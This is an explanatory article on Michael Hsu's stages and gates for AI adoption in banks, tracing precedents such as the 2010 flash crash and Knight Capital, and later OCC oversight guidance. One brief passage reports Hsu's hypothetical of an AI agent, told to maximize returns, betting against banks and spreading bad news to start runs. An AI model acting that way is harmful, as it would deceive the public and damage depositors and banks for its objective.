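# Michael Hsu's stages of AI adoption in banking and the gates between them

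## What stages and gates did Hsu propose for AI in banks?

Michael Hsu's stages of AI adoption describe how much of its work a bank has handed over to artificial intelligence. Hsu set them out in June 2024 as head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that charters and supervises US national banks. In the first stage, AI supplies information and a person decides. In the second, it works beside the person, and in the third, it acts on its own. Hsu wanted banks to set gates between the stages. A gate is a checkpoint, fixed in advance, where the bank pauses until its controls and lines of responsibility are ready for the next stage. Controls are the rules, limits, checks and procedures that prevent, detect or contain errors and misuse.

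Hsu served as Acting Comptroller from 10 May 2021 to 10 February 2025. The OCC's official biography, *Michael J. Hsu*, says the agency supervises nearly 1,100 institutions, from community banks to the largest international ones. Before joining the OCC, Hsu worked at the Federal Reserve, where he chaired a committee overseeing the biggest banks operating in the United States. He became Acting Comptroller without Senate confirmation. In American Banker's *Q&A* of January 2025, he explained that Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen had picked him as first deputy comptroller, and that by law the first deputy takes over when the top post is empty.

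### The 2023 speech

Hsu had the idea a year before the speech in which he named the stages. In *Tokenization and AI in Banking*, a speech to an American Bankers Association conference of risk and compliance officers in June, Hsu (2023) said that a car with better brakes can safely go faster. He drew three principles from this for banks facing fast-moving technology.

The first principle was to innovate in stages, starting with what the bank can control, expanding only when ready, watching the results, adjusting and repeating. The second was to build the brakes while building the engine, which meant giving risk and compliance staff a say in decisions from the start. Hsu compared the alternative to a movie plot that bankers already know. A bank launches a product without those staff, gains customers and becomes a leader. Then problems appear, and the same staff have to clean up. The third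 principle was to engage regulators early and often, asking for permission rather than forgiveness.

At that point Hsu thought banks were treating AI cautiously, though he worried that fear of missing out might erode that caution. He had also begun to develop his argument about accountability. An AI system's behavior drifts from its original programming as it learns, and outside vendors often build the system, so everyone involved has some room to say the fault lies elsewhere when it goes wrong. He mentioned gates only in passing, in the phrase "guardrails and gates", in a general account of how banks approve new products. He didn't specify where the gates would stand or what would open them until the following year.

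### Why the pauses have to come first

Hsu spoke by livestream at a conference that the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings US financial regulators together on systemic risk, held with the Brookings Institution on 6 and 7 June 2024. The OCC (2024) released his longer written remarks the same day, and they contain the full proposal.

Hsu (2024), in *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, distinguished two dangers of AI. Criminals and hostile states can use it as a weapon, for fraud, cyberattacks and disinformation. Banks and other firms use it as a tool, which does damage when they adopt it faster than they build the controls. The stages and gates address this second danger.

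In Hsu's account, a bank begins with a sensible innovation and rivals copy it, starting a race for revenue and market share in which banks put off risk management. Risks build up, unseen or unaddressed, until what Hsu called "an eventual reckoning". He thought it extremely difficult for even a careful bank to recognize during the race when growth needs to wait for controls and slow down, because the pressure to keep up overwhelms its objective judgment. The bank therefore has to choose its stopping points before the race begins.

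For that last step Hsu cited existing guidance, the OCC's *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017). It tells banks to finish due diligence and approvals before a launch, set exposure limits, and decide which measurements would signal that they should exit. It also tells management to discuss plans with its OCC supervisors before developing a new activity, especially one that departs substantially from the existing business. The guidance already covers most of what a gate requires. Hsu proposed applying the same discipline again each time AI takes over more of the decision, when a bank might otherwise treat its initial approval as covering everything that followed.

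### The two precedents

Hsu rested the race argument on two episodes, derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis and crypto before the collapse of 2022.

The derivatives case involved credit derivatives, which are private contracts that pass the risk of a default on a bond or loan from one party to another. After a trade, the two sides are supposed to confirm the terms in writing. In the early 2000s many did this by fax, which couldn't keep up as trading grew. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later investigated and reported in *Credit Derivatives* (2007) that average weekly trades at large firms rose from 644 in 2004 to 1,450 in 2005. By September 2005 the 14 biggest dealers had a total of 153,860 unconfirmed trades, 63 percent of them more than 30 days old.

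Hedge funds made the problem worse by transferring their side of a trade to someone else without telling the dealer. Dealers often found out only when a payment arrived from a stranger, which could take 90 days or more. They had a contractual right to refuse such transfers, but none wanted to use it for fear of losing business to dealers that allowed them.

So the pressure Hsu describes was real, but GAO's account doesn't fit his claim that firms can't see the danger in the moment. Bank examiners knew about the backlogs as early as late 2003, and one bank's managers did too. People saw the problem for most of two years but couldn't fix it one firm at a time.

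The Federal Reserve Bank of New York prompted the fix in September 2005 by calling in the 14 dealers and their American and foreign regulators. The dealers agreed to cut the old backlog in steps (30 percent by the end of January 2006, 50 by April, 70 by June), automate confirmation, adopt a common rule against transferring trades without consent, and send regulators monthly data. They beat every target. By October 2006 trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days had fallen by 94 percent, from 97,650 to 5,558. No dealer had to stop growing, and monthly trading rose from around 130,000 to more than 190,000 trades. The backlog had also done little damage. Only two of the dealers GAO interviewed reported a loss of $1 million or more from a backlog error, and they called the losses immaterial. The episode is good evidence that competition delays controls, but weaker evidence of a reckoning, since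 the dealers had cleared most of the backlog well before the crisis.

Crypto clearly had its reckoning, with close to $2 trillion in value disappearing in 2022. Hsu pointed to the exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said afterwards that he hadn't been trying to manage risk, and to the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital, where press accounts described a laid-back chief risk officer. The precedent fits poorly, though, because a gate presupposes a firm that wants controls but is late in building them. In 2023 Hsu had himself attributed the failure of the crypto platforms to outright fraud, poor risk management, or both, and it is hard to see how a self-imposed checkpoint would help such a firm.

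### Inputs, co-pilots, agents

Hsu took the three stages from the history of electronic trading. Computers first gave traders prices and forecasts on a screen, later guided what the traders did, and in the end bought and sold by themselves on coded instructions. AI, he said, appears to be following a similar path:

- **Input stage.** AI supplies information or forecasts. A person decides and acts.
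- **Co-pilot stage.** AI assists and guides a person's actions, so that the person does more, faster.
- **Agent stage.** AI carries out decisions itself, on behalf of a person or a firm.

The order matters because, according to Hsu, the "risks and negative consequences" of weak controls rise "steeply" from one stage to the next. He gave no measurement of this increase. His one illustration was the flash crash, a sudden market plunge. Such plunges can happen much more easily with algorithmic trading, which therefore needs far more elaborate controls than a screen of prices does.

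Hsu called the stages "conceptual" and wrote that banks in practice use many methods to introduce new products safely. Other factors may matter as much as the stage, such as whether the product deals directly with customers or how much it affects a critical operation. Controls, he wrote, should be in proportion to a bank's exposures, its business and its use of models. He took this standard from 2011 guidance on model risk management (how banks test, approve and monitor their quantitative models), which the OCC has since replaced. The gates were therefore never meant to be equally strict everywhere. An agent that files internal documents could reasonably face an easier gate than a co-pilot that helps staff turn down mortgages.

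### What opens a gate

Before opening a gate, a bank should make sure that proper controls are in place and accountability is clearly established. American Banker's *Hsu says banks and AI companies should share responsibility for model errors* (2024) described the gates as points where firms can pause and evaluate AI's role before expanding it.

Banks are already familiar with the first test. Hsu illustrated the second with a case involving Air Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveler could buy a ticket and claim the reduced rate within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt went to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and won.

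Hsu thought the result was obvious and the airline's defense revealing. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, as though the chatbot were a separate entity responsible for itself. Hsu reasoned that when a web page is faulty or an employee is incompetent, a company can find out who is at fault and put a control in place. But if an opaque chatbot that runs on other companies' technology goes wrong, most companies would struggle to say who was responsible or how to fix it.

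The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) gives this reading less support than Hsu's account implies. "Separate legal entity" was the tribunal's description of what the airline was in effect suggesting. Hsu treated the chatbot as a large language model from an outside supplier, but the decision gives no basis for this because Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. The airline also seemed to know how to fix the problem. In February 2023 a representative admitted the "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The events took place in November 2022, a year earlier than Hsu said. The tribunal readily held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages.

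A narrower version of the point is still useful. Courts may settle quickly who pays, but the bank can still have no idea which of its own staff should have caught the error. The case also supports one of Hsu's qualifications. The chatbot was at the Input stage by function, because it only gave information and a person decided what to do with it. It still did harm, because that person was a customer with no reason to doubt it.

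In a second example, a bank chief executive told Hsu that an AI model could safely extend credit cards to a significant portion of the people the bank's standard methods had turned down. But nobody could easily explain the model's decisions. US law requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, so such a bank would have trouble passing the accountability test, however well the model predicted repayment.

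Hsu doubted that a bank could meet the test alone. He thought responsibility should fall on whoever is most able to affect the outcome, which with AI is often the model's supplier. He proposed a "shared responsibility" framework modeled on cloud computing, where customer and provider divide security work according to the service the customer buys. No such division existed for AI when he spoke, and he thought contracts and lawsuits alone were unlikely to produce one.

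### A worked example

Hsu gave no numbers, so an invented example helps show what would have to be checked at a gate. Suppose a bank's system for flagging suspicious payments wrongly flags 100 honest ones a day.

At the Input stage, the system lists its flags and an attentive analyst examines each one. She catches 80 of the 100 mistaken flags, and the other 20 customers have their payments blocked. At the co-pilot stage, the system writes a recommendation on each flag for the analyst to confirm. She has more cases to get through and the recommendations look convincing, so she relies on them. She now catches 40 mistakes, and 60 customers have their payments blocked. At the agent stage, the system blocks payments itself. Unless another control replaces the analyst, all 100 customers have their payments blocked.

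The software is no worse at the end than at the beginning. The only change is in how many of its mistakes people remove, which a bank would miss if it tested only the software's accuracy.

So before the Co-pilot stage, the bank has to use the gate to test the analyst and the system together, at the pace they'll work. It could slip payments it knows to be legitimate into the queue and count how many the analyst releases. If it had set a minimum of 80 in 100 beforehand, a result of 40 would stop it from moving to the Co-pilot stage. The bank would also have to decide who is responsible for a wrong block that the analyst confirmed: the analyst, the manager who set the pace, or the team that bought the system.

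At the gate before the Agent stage, the bank has to decide what will replace the analyst. It might hold a flagged payment for an hour and message the customer, run a second, independent check, or cap the number of blocks the agent can make before a person has to review them. To do as well as the attentive analyst, these replacements together must catch 80 of the 100. A named person also needs the authority to switch the agent off, and the contract with the supplier has to specify who fixes what.

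The harm in this example rises by 40 customers at each step, which is a steady slope and not a steep one. To get Hsu's steepness, something else has to grow. Volume is the likely candidate, because an analyst limits how many payments the bank can screen and an agent doesn't. If the bank used its new freedom to screen five times as many payments at the same error rate, it would wrongly block 500 a day. (The example leaves out the thefts that faster screening might stop, which a real bank would want to weigh.)

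### Who holds the gate?

Hsu's own premises give grounds for an objection. If competition distorts a bank's judgment about when to slow down, it would presumably also distort its judgment about whether its controls are "proper". The bank decides where to put each gate, sets the criteria for passing it and judges whether it has met them. Hsu's 2024 account of the gates doesn't include his 2023 principle about asking regulators for permission, so the bank decides when to open each one. A speech also isn't binding on anyone, even when the head of the OCC gives it.

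An early commitment makes it harder for a bank to lower its standards quietly later. If managers wrote down in January that analysts must catch 80 in 100, they can't settle for 40 in June because a rival has launched something without overruling their own document in view of the board and the examiners. Hsu (2024), in *Evolving Bank Supervision*, described supervision as a "ground game" of regular examinations and conversations, with the authority to escalate when persuasion fails. He credited it with keeping banks largely unharmed when crypto collapsed.

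In November 2021, under Hsu, the OCC (2021) began requiring any bank that wanted to enter certain crypto activities to show that it had adequate controls, notify its supervisors and wait for them to state in writing that they did not object. The regulator decided whether a bank could proceed, so Hsu's best evidence that gates work comes from a stricter kind than the one he proposed for AI. The weakness of this stricter kind is that new leadership at the regulator can remove it. On 7 March 2025, less than a month after Hsu left, the OCC (2025) rescinded the requirement under his successor, Rodney Hood, who said the change would reduce the burden on banks and that the agency still expected strong risk management.

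Hsu acknowledged that examination also has limits. Supervisors can't cover every risk at every bank, and after public criticism they tend to retreat into checklists, so a gate could easily become another checklist item. The derivatives backlog points to a harder problem, because the dealers could not stop the transfers on their own even though examiners were already watching the backlog at each bank. A written commitment may well protect a bank from its own wishful thinking, but it does much less to protect a bank that keeps its word from losing customers to one that made no such promise. The dealers solved this by accepting the same rule and deadlines at the same time, and Hsu did not propose that banks do the same for AI.

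## What do the safeguards in electronic trading show about gates?

Electronic trading is the only evidence Hsu offered that weak controls become more dangerous as machines take over more of the work. Computers first informed traders, then assisted them, and then traded on their own. A screen of prices needs few controls because a trader still places the orders, but Hsu thought that preventing flash crashes in the last phase takes "a much more sophisticated set of controls".

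Most of the controls that trading acquired aren't gates, though. A gate applies before a system gains autonomy, while a circuit breaker halts or slows a running system when it crosses a preset limit. A bank can use both. In the earlier example of payment screening, the cap on how many payments the agent may block before a person reviews them is a circuit breaker, and the bank makes sure at the gate that the cap works.

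In his written remarks, Hsu refers to gates and to pauses in growth, but never to circuit breakers. His wording in the livestreamed talk may have differed, but American Banker and Banking Dive reported only gates, and the co-host's summary, Brookings' *AI and financial stability* (2024), mentions neither gates nor circuit breakers. The lawyers Hashmall, Sewell and colleagues (2024), in *Treasury and FSOC Sharpen Focus on Risks of AI in the Financial Sector*, likened the gates to keeping a human in the loop, which is different from a circuit breaker. Hsu came closest to the term in January 2024, when he called for "better brakes" on systemic risk in a discussion of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, not of AI, according to Reg Report's *Reflecting on ‘lessons learned’ from ’23 bank failures, Hsu urges ‘better brakes’* (2024).

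### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Hsu's source on flash crashes is a newspaper story about the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average swung by 1,010 points. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US securities and futures, investigated the crash together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their joint report at length.

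At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that pays out according to the level of the S&P 500 share index, and the fund wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

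Trading volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. Under the rule, the algorithm sells about 9,000 contracts if traders exchange 100,000 in a minute. If panic doubles the trading to 200,000, it sells 18,000, even though there may be fewer willing buyers than before. By 2:45 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050, less than 1 percent of that morning's level.

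At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had programmed it to do so when waiting orders were about to push the price more than 6 index points out of range. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no orders could execute. The exchange then ran an auction to set a new starting price. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

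The five-second pause didn't stop the algorithm. The whole sale took about 20 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the selling continued while prices recovered. The pause presumably helped by giving buyers time to come back, but it covered only the futures. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Many of those trades were on orders from ordinary customers.

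One detail in FOW comes close to a test of Hsu's stages. The same fund had earlier made a sale of similar size using a mixture of manual and algorithmic trading, which took about five hours. In the later sale, an algorithm had full control, and it finished in 20 minutes and helped crash the market. The two sales aren't fully comparable, because buy orders waiting for the E-mini had already fallen from $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion when the algorithm started.

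The other algorithms in the market are harder to fit into Hsu's account. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade that day and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders, the fastest automated firms, responded to price changes during the crash just as they had earlier in the week. Together with slower market makers, these firms never held more than about 6,000 contracts, while the order was to sell 75,000. Any of them could have tested its software on 5 May and found nothing wrong. A gate inside a single firm would not have revealed the danger, which came from how much one seller was about to sell to all of them at once.

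### How the safeguards work and when they came

The oldest safeguard is the market-wide halt, which US exchanges adopted after the crash of October 1987. Exchanges and regulators have since raised and lowered its trigger. By 1998 the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes when the Dow fell 350 points and for an hour at 550. That April the SEC approved much higher triggers out of concern that early halts might spark panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. The flash crash didn't reach the new levels. Afterwards the SEC asked exchanges to reconsider a threshold that was "rarely triggered", and in 2012 it approved lower ones.

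Under the present rules, which the SEC explains in a bulletin for investors, exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if, before 3:25 p.m., the S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent from the previous day's close. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

In response to the flash crash, the SEC approved a trial of trading halts for single stocks in June 2010. On 31 May 2012, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, it approved the price bands that replaced them. The bands sit a set percentage above and below a stock's average price over the last few minutes, and exchanges may not execute a trade outside them. If the price stays at a band, trading pauses for five minutes. *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, explains that every other market must observe the pause.

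The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, applies to brokers. It requires a broker to check each order before it reaches an exchange, and to block orders that look like mistakes or that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on credit or capital. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. (The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, so the flash crash can't have been the only reason for it.)

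### Knight Capital

The market access rule had applied to Knight Capital for about a year when Knight lost more than $460 million in one morning. Knight was a broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software update.

In late July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. It updated a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it bought and stopped when a customer's order was full, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting the function. The new code also reused the switch that had once turned on the old function.

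When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and didn't stop. In 45 minutes Knight turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Knight hadn't put in the checks that the rule required. Nothing compared the orders leaving the system with the orders entering it. The account where the stray trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Human monitoring didn't help much either. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched the positions grow on a monitor that lagged and didn't show the limits. Knight had no procedure for shutting the system down, so the engineers tried to repair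 it while it traded. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

Price-based breakers were a weak defense here. Trials of single-stock pauses had been running for two years, but the SEC linked Knight's orders to price moves of more than 10 percent in only 37 of the 154 stocks. The serious problem was the quantity one firm was trading, and Knight's own controls were best placed to detect it.

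The Knight case is a reason for caution about relying on gates. Knight had rolled the code out in stages and had reviewed its controls when the rule came in. But the SEC (2013) found that in this review Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, when it should have considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. A bank could open a gate based on the same kind of review. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

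### What halts do to a market

A halt can also change how people trade before it happens. Investors who fear getting stuck in a closed market have a reason to sell while they still can, and their selling pushes prices closer to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modeled the same market with and without a market-wide halt. As prices approached the trigger, volatility rose drastically, trading spiked and the halt became more likely. Their data on real markets supported the model. A halt could still raise or lower investors' overall welfare, so they didn't conclude that halts are a mistake.

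China had a worse experience with its market-wide circuit breakers, which tripped on 4 and 7 January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that they failed to steady the market, delayed the discovery of fair prices and increased volatility. Individual investors dominate trading in China, so the result may not apply to markets dominated by professionals.

The American price bands also worked badly on 24 August 2015. Shares plunged at the opening and the bands triggered more than 1,200 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders can't easily tell what a basket is worth when some of its shares aren't trading, so pausing the shares could disrupt trading in the funds. The SEC later approved a change to make exchanges reopen paused securities in more similar ways. In an industry commentary, Pollackov welcomed the change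 as progress.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7 percent trigger halted the whole US market four times. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, compared those weeks with the weeks around the flash crash in *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020). It emphasized how well the market had held up in 2020, even though a standard measure of expected volatility was twice as high as around the flash crash. Hui Chen, in an article from MIT Sloan, questioned whether the market had needed so many pauses while it absorbed a shock to the economy itself.

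In the flash crash, prices were plainly wrong, and traders needed only a few seconds to notice. In March 2020, investors were working out what a pandemic would do to company profits, and 15 minutes wasn't enough to settle that. Halts seem to work best when the problem is in the trading system itself. A better trigger might also help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading at a set level of volatility instead of a set price, and finds in a model that this reduces the side effects.

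### Did anyone build a gate?

Hsu's claim about controls fits electronic trading well. Each increase in automation required protections that were unnecessary when people placed the orders, and those protections had to work as fast as the software. Knight's staff could see the problem on a screen but responded much too slowly.

The history gives much less support to gates, because no exchange or regulator held algorithms back until the controls were ready. Market-wide halts followed the crash of 1987, and single-stock pauses and price bands followed the crash of 2010. CME's five-second pause was in place before the 2010 crash, but it was also a circuit breaker rather than a gate.

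One can read this as support for Hsu, since trading had no gates and suffered as a result. But people may have learned which controls they needed only by watching markets fail, in which case a gate in 2009 would have tested for the wrong things. Which reading is right probably depends on the type of failure. Even without hindsight, someone at the mutual fund could have asked what the algorithm would do if prices collapsed, and someone at Knight could have asked how to switch off the router. But it is hard to imagine a firm foreseeing, when it wrote its checklist, that a sale of futures would lead to absurd prices in 300 other securities.

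AI trading may give regulators a chance to reverse the order, though they start with limited knowledge. In May 2024 advisers to the CFTC reported that they had little direct information about which firms were using AI, and they listed the extent of human involvement in autonomous trading among the open issues. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has since said that algorithms which trade or give advice will need guardrails and that the agency may write new rules, according to WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. At a forum on 28 October 2026 he asked how existing rules apply to software that trades crypto for its users, and who is accountable for what it does, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). His second question is close to Hsu's accountability test. But Selig was still asking the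 industry for ideas and promised only a "grounded" approach, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

### Stopping a bank's system

Most of what banks do is very different from trading on a stock exchange, where everyone can see the price and a sudden jump in it is a quick, if crude, sign of trouble. Lending has no similar signal. If an AI model starts turning down creditworthy applicants, they may never learn that the refusals were mistakes. If it approves loans too freely, the bad ones can take months or years to show.

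Hsu's nightmare scenario shows the limits of a market halt. He imagined an AI agent, told to maximize stock returns, that bets against a group of banks and then spreads bad news to start runs on them. An exchange could halt trading in the banks' shares, but depositors would keep withdrawing their money.

Stopping also does more harm in banking than in trading. A 15-minute halt delays a share trade, and most investors can wait. But a stop can be an emergency even on an exchange, as when a data center fault blacked out CME's markets in November 2025 (Pringle, 2025, *Futures and Treasuries markets on CME blacked out overnight*). In banking, a payment that doesn't arrive can mean a missed payroll or a lost house purchase, and a bank that halts its lending system refuses every applicant until the system restarts.

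The market access rule is a better model for banks than the trading halt because it doesn't depend on a price. A bank can limit how much money an agent moves in an hour, how many customers it blocks, or how far its refusal rate may drift from last month's, and it can check each action before it takes effect. Knight's $2 million limit shows that the bank has to build such a limit into the system, so that crossing it automatically stops the next action without waiting for a person to notice. The magnet effect is less of a worry, since customers can't rush to act before a limit they don't know about. A public limit, such as a cap on withdrawals, could well bring the effect back.

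The bank would still need another way to handle the work when a limit trips. Suppose the payment-screening agent now checks five times as many payments as the analyst used to. If it stops, she can take back at most a fifth of them, and the bank has to let the rest through unchecked or make those customers wait. The bank should find that out at the gate, while she still has the job.

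## Have US bank supervisors taken up the idea of gates?

US bank supervisors have taken up part of the idea, as a suggestion. In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a guide to banks' use of AI, which includes approval at "meaningful lifecycle gates" among its practices. Neither this guide nor the joint guidance that US bank regulators issued in April 2026 requires a bank to have such gates or to pause before it gives AI more autonomy.

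### The guidance Hsu relied on

Hsu drew on two OCC documents, the 2017 principles for new products and the 2011 guidance on model risk management, which the OCC wrote with the Federal Reserve. The 2011 guidance was a response to the financial crisis. According to an opinion column in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks before 2008 relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together in extreme conditions, and too few people had the independence to challenge them. Under the guidance, each model had a named owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and ongoing monitoring. A bank that did all this would already have done some of the work needed to pass Hsu's accountability test.

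On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance with new guidance, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). It still covers testing, validation and monitoring, but the agencies promise not to criticize a bank for failing to comply with it. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In its news release, the OCC (2026) linked the change to its efforts to reduce "unnecessary burden".

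The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". They said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of them.

The April change did not affect the 2017 principles. The bulletin rescinds four documents: the 2011 guidance, a handbook booklet on the same subject, a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering. Unless the OCC has withdrawn the 2017 principles separately, a bank launching an AI agent should still follow them, as it would for any other new product.

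The April exclusion doesn't match Hsu's stages, because the agencies defined it by type of technology, while his stages depend on who acts. If the payment-screening system from the earlier example is an ordinary statistical model, the April guidance probably covers it even at the Agent stage, when it blocks payments without anyone's approval. If the bank instead uses a large language model to list payments for the analyst to examine, the guidance doesn't apply, even though the system is only at the Input stage.

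The American Banker column argued that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit large language models, but that removing it without a replacement was dangerous. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to face the risks, even if regulators thought the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance. In a May report, the OCC warned that AI was "significantly transforming" the cyber threats to banks. The law firm Goodwin, in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), correctly took the report as a sign that more was coming.

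### The November framework

The OCC filled the gap for its own banks on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the agency's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The term comes from a recent executive order and doesn't mean AI beyond human ability.

Examiners may use the framework, but the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should fit their work to the bank's size and to what is at stake in each use of AI. They shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a bank makes bad loans because of an AI lending model, for instance, it should manage that as credit risk.

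The framework may influence banks more than its wording implies. Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A bank that knows what its examiner may ask has good reason to prepare an answer.

The OCC sorted sixteen components into six pillars. The law firm summary Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) goes through them one at a time, and nearly every practice in it is something a bank "may" do:

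- **Purpose.** The bank writes down what the system is for, what it must not do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person has to review or suspend it.
- **Risk.** Before deployment and after any material change, the bank assesses what would happen if the system failed. It considers, among other things, whether the damage could be undone, how customers would be affected and how much the system does without a person.
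- **Control.** This pillar includes human approval and monitoring, model risk management, data, privacy, legal compliance and cybersecurity. The more an agent has permission to do, the more an intruder could do with it, so the bank may treat those permissions as part of what it has to defend.
- **Oversight.** The bank keeps a complete inventory of its AI, names the executives and owners responsible for each use, and gives someone authority to approve or refuse at the lifecycle gates.
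- **Resilience.** The bank plans how to detect a failure, contain it and recover while essential business continues. For more consequential or autonomous uses, it tests those plans, including how to suspend the system.
- **Assurance.** Testing, records, checks on suppliers and internal audit provide evidence that the controls still work.

The OCC has put both kinds of safeguard in one document, with gates under Oversight and circuit breakers mostly under Resilience. An examiner following this framework would have had reason to ask Knight Capital for the shutdown procedure it lacked.

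### Ranking by consequences

To help examiners and banks decide which systems deserve the most attention, the OCC says a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how much of the deciding and acting the bank has handed over) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by the AI's technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

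Suppose, for example, that the simple agent makes 1,000 payments a day and sends one of them, for $2,000, to the wrong person, who keeps the money. The drafting model writes 1,000 memos a day and makes a mistake in 50. Readers catch 45 of those mistakes, and the other 5 cost $20 each to fix later. The drafting model is wrong 50 times as often, but its mistakes cost the bank $100 a day, while the agent's cost $2,000.

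The example also shows a gap in the April guidance. The agencies' definition of a "model" leaves out software that only follows fixed rules, with no statistical or financial theory behind it. The simple agent, which the OCC now uses to illustrate higher risk, would therefore probably have fallen outside that guidance even if the agencies had not excluded agentic AI.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The tiers, like the rest of the document, are an aid to judgment that banks don't have to adopt.

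### Approving and watching

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors the system while it runs and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

The analyst in the payment example is in the loop if the agent needs her confirmation to block a payment. She is on the loop if the agent blocks payments by itself while she watches a dashboard and can release them. Whether watching is enough depends partly on whether she can undo the agent's mistakes. Releasing an honest payment an hour after the agent blocked it usually means only a delay for the customer, but an hour may be far too late to recover money that an agent has sent to a thief. The OCC therefore suggests adjusting the level of human involvement to how reversible the actions are, as well as to their consequences,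 the agent's autonomy and the volume of work.

The words "practical ability" matter a great deal. On the morning of Knight's losses, its staff were in a sense on the loop because they had the authority to act, but they had no workable way to do it.

Having a human in the loop can likewise provide little oversight. The analyst is in the loop at both the Input stage and the Co-pilot stage, but she catches only half as many mistakes at the Co-pilot stage. If a form covered only whether a human was in the loop, the answer would be the same at both stages. The OCC's attention to volume should help an examiner notice the drop, but Hsu's separate gate before the Co-pilot stage is a more direct way to catch it.

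Firms already find it difficult to keep people approving what AI agents do. Participants from banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators discussed the challenges of such human-in-the-loop practices at a Treasury roundtable on 7 April 2026, according to U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). In response, firms were adopting risk limits, scenario analysis and real-time monitoring, sometimes using AI agents for part of that work. Of these measures, only scenario analysis is the kind a bank would use at a gate, because limits and monitoring catch problems in a system that is already running.

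### How the framework compares with Hsu's gates

| | Hsu's proposal | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | The bank, to itself | OCC examiners, if they choose |
| What makes controls stricter | Mainly how much the AI does by itself, with allowance for the bank's business and exposures | Consequences of failure, transfer of agency, degree of human oversight |
| Order of adoption | Input, Co-pilot, Agent | No fixed order |
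| When the bank reviews | Before each new stage | Before deployment and after a material change |
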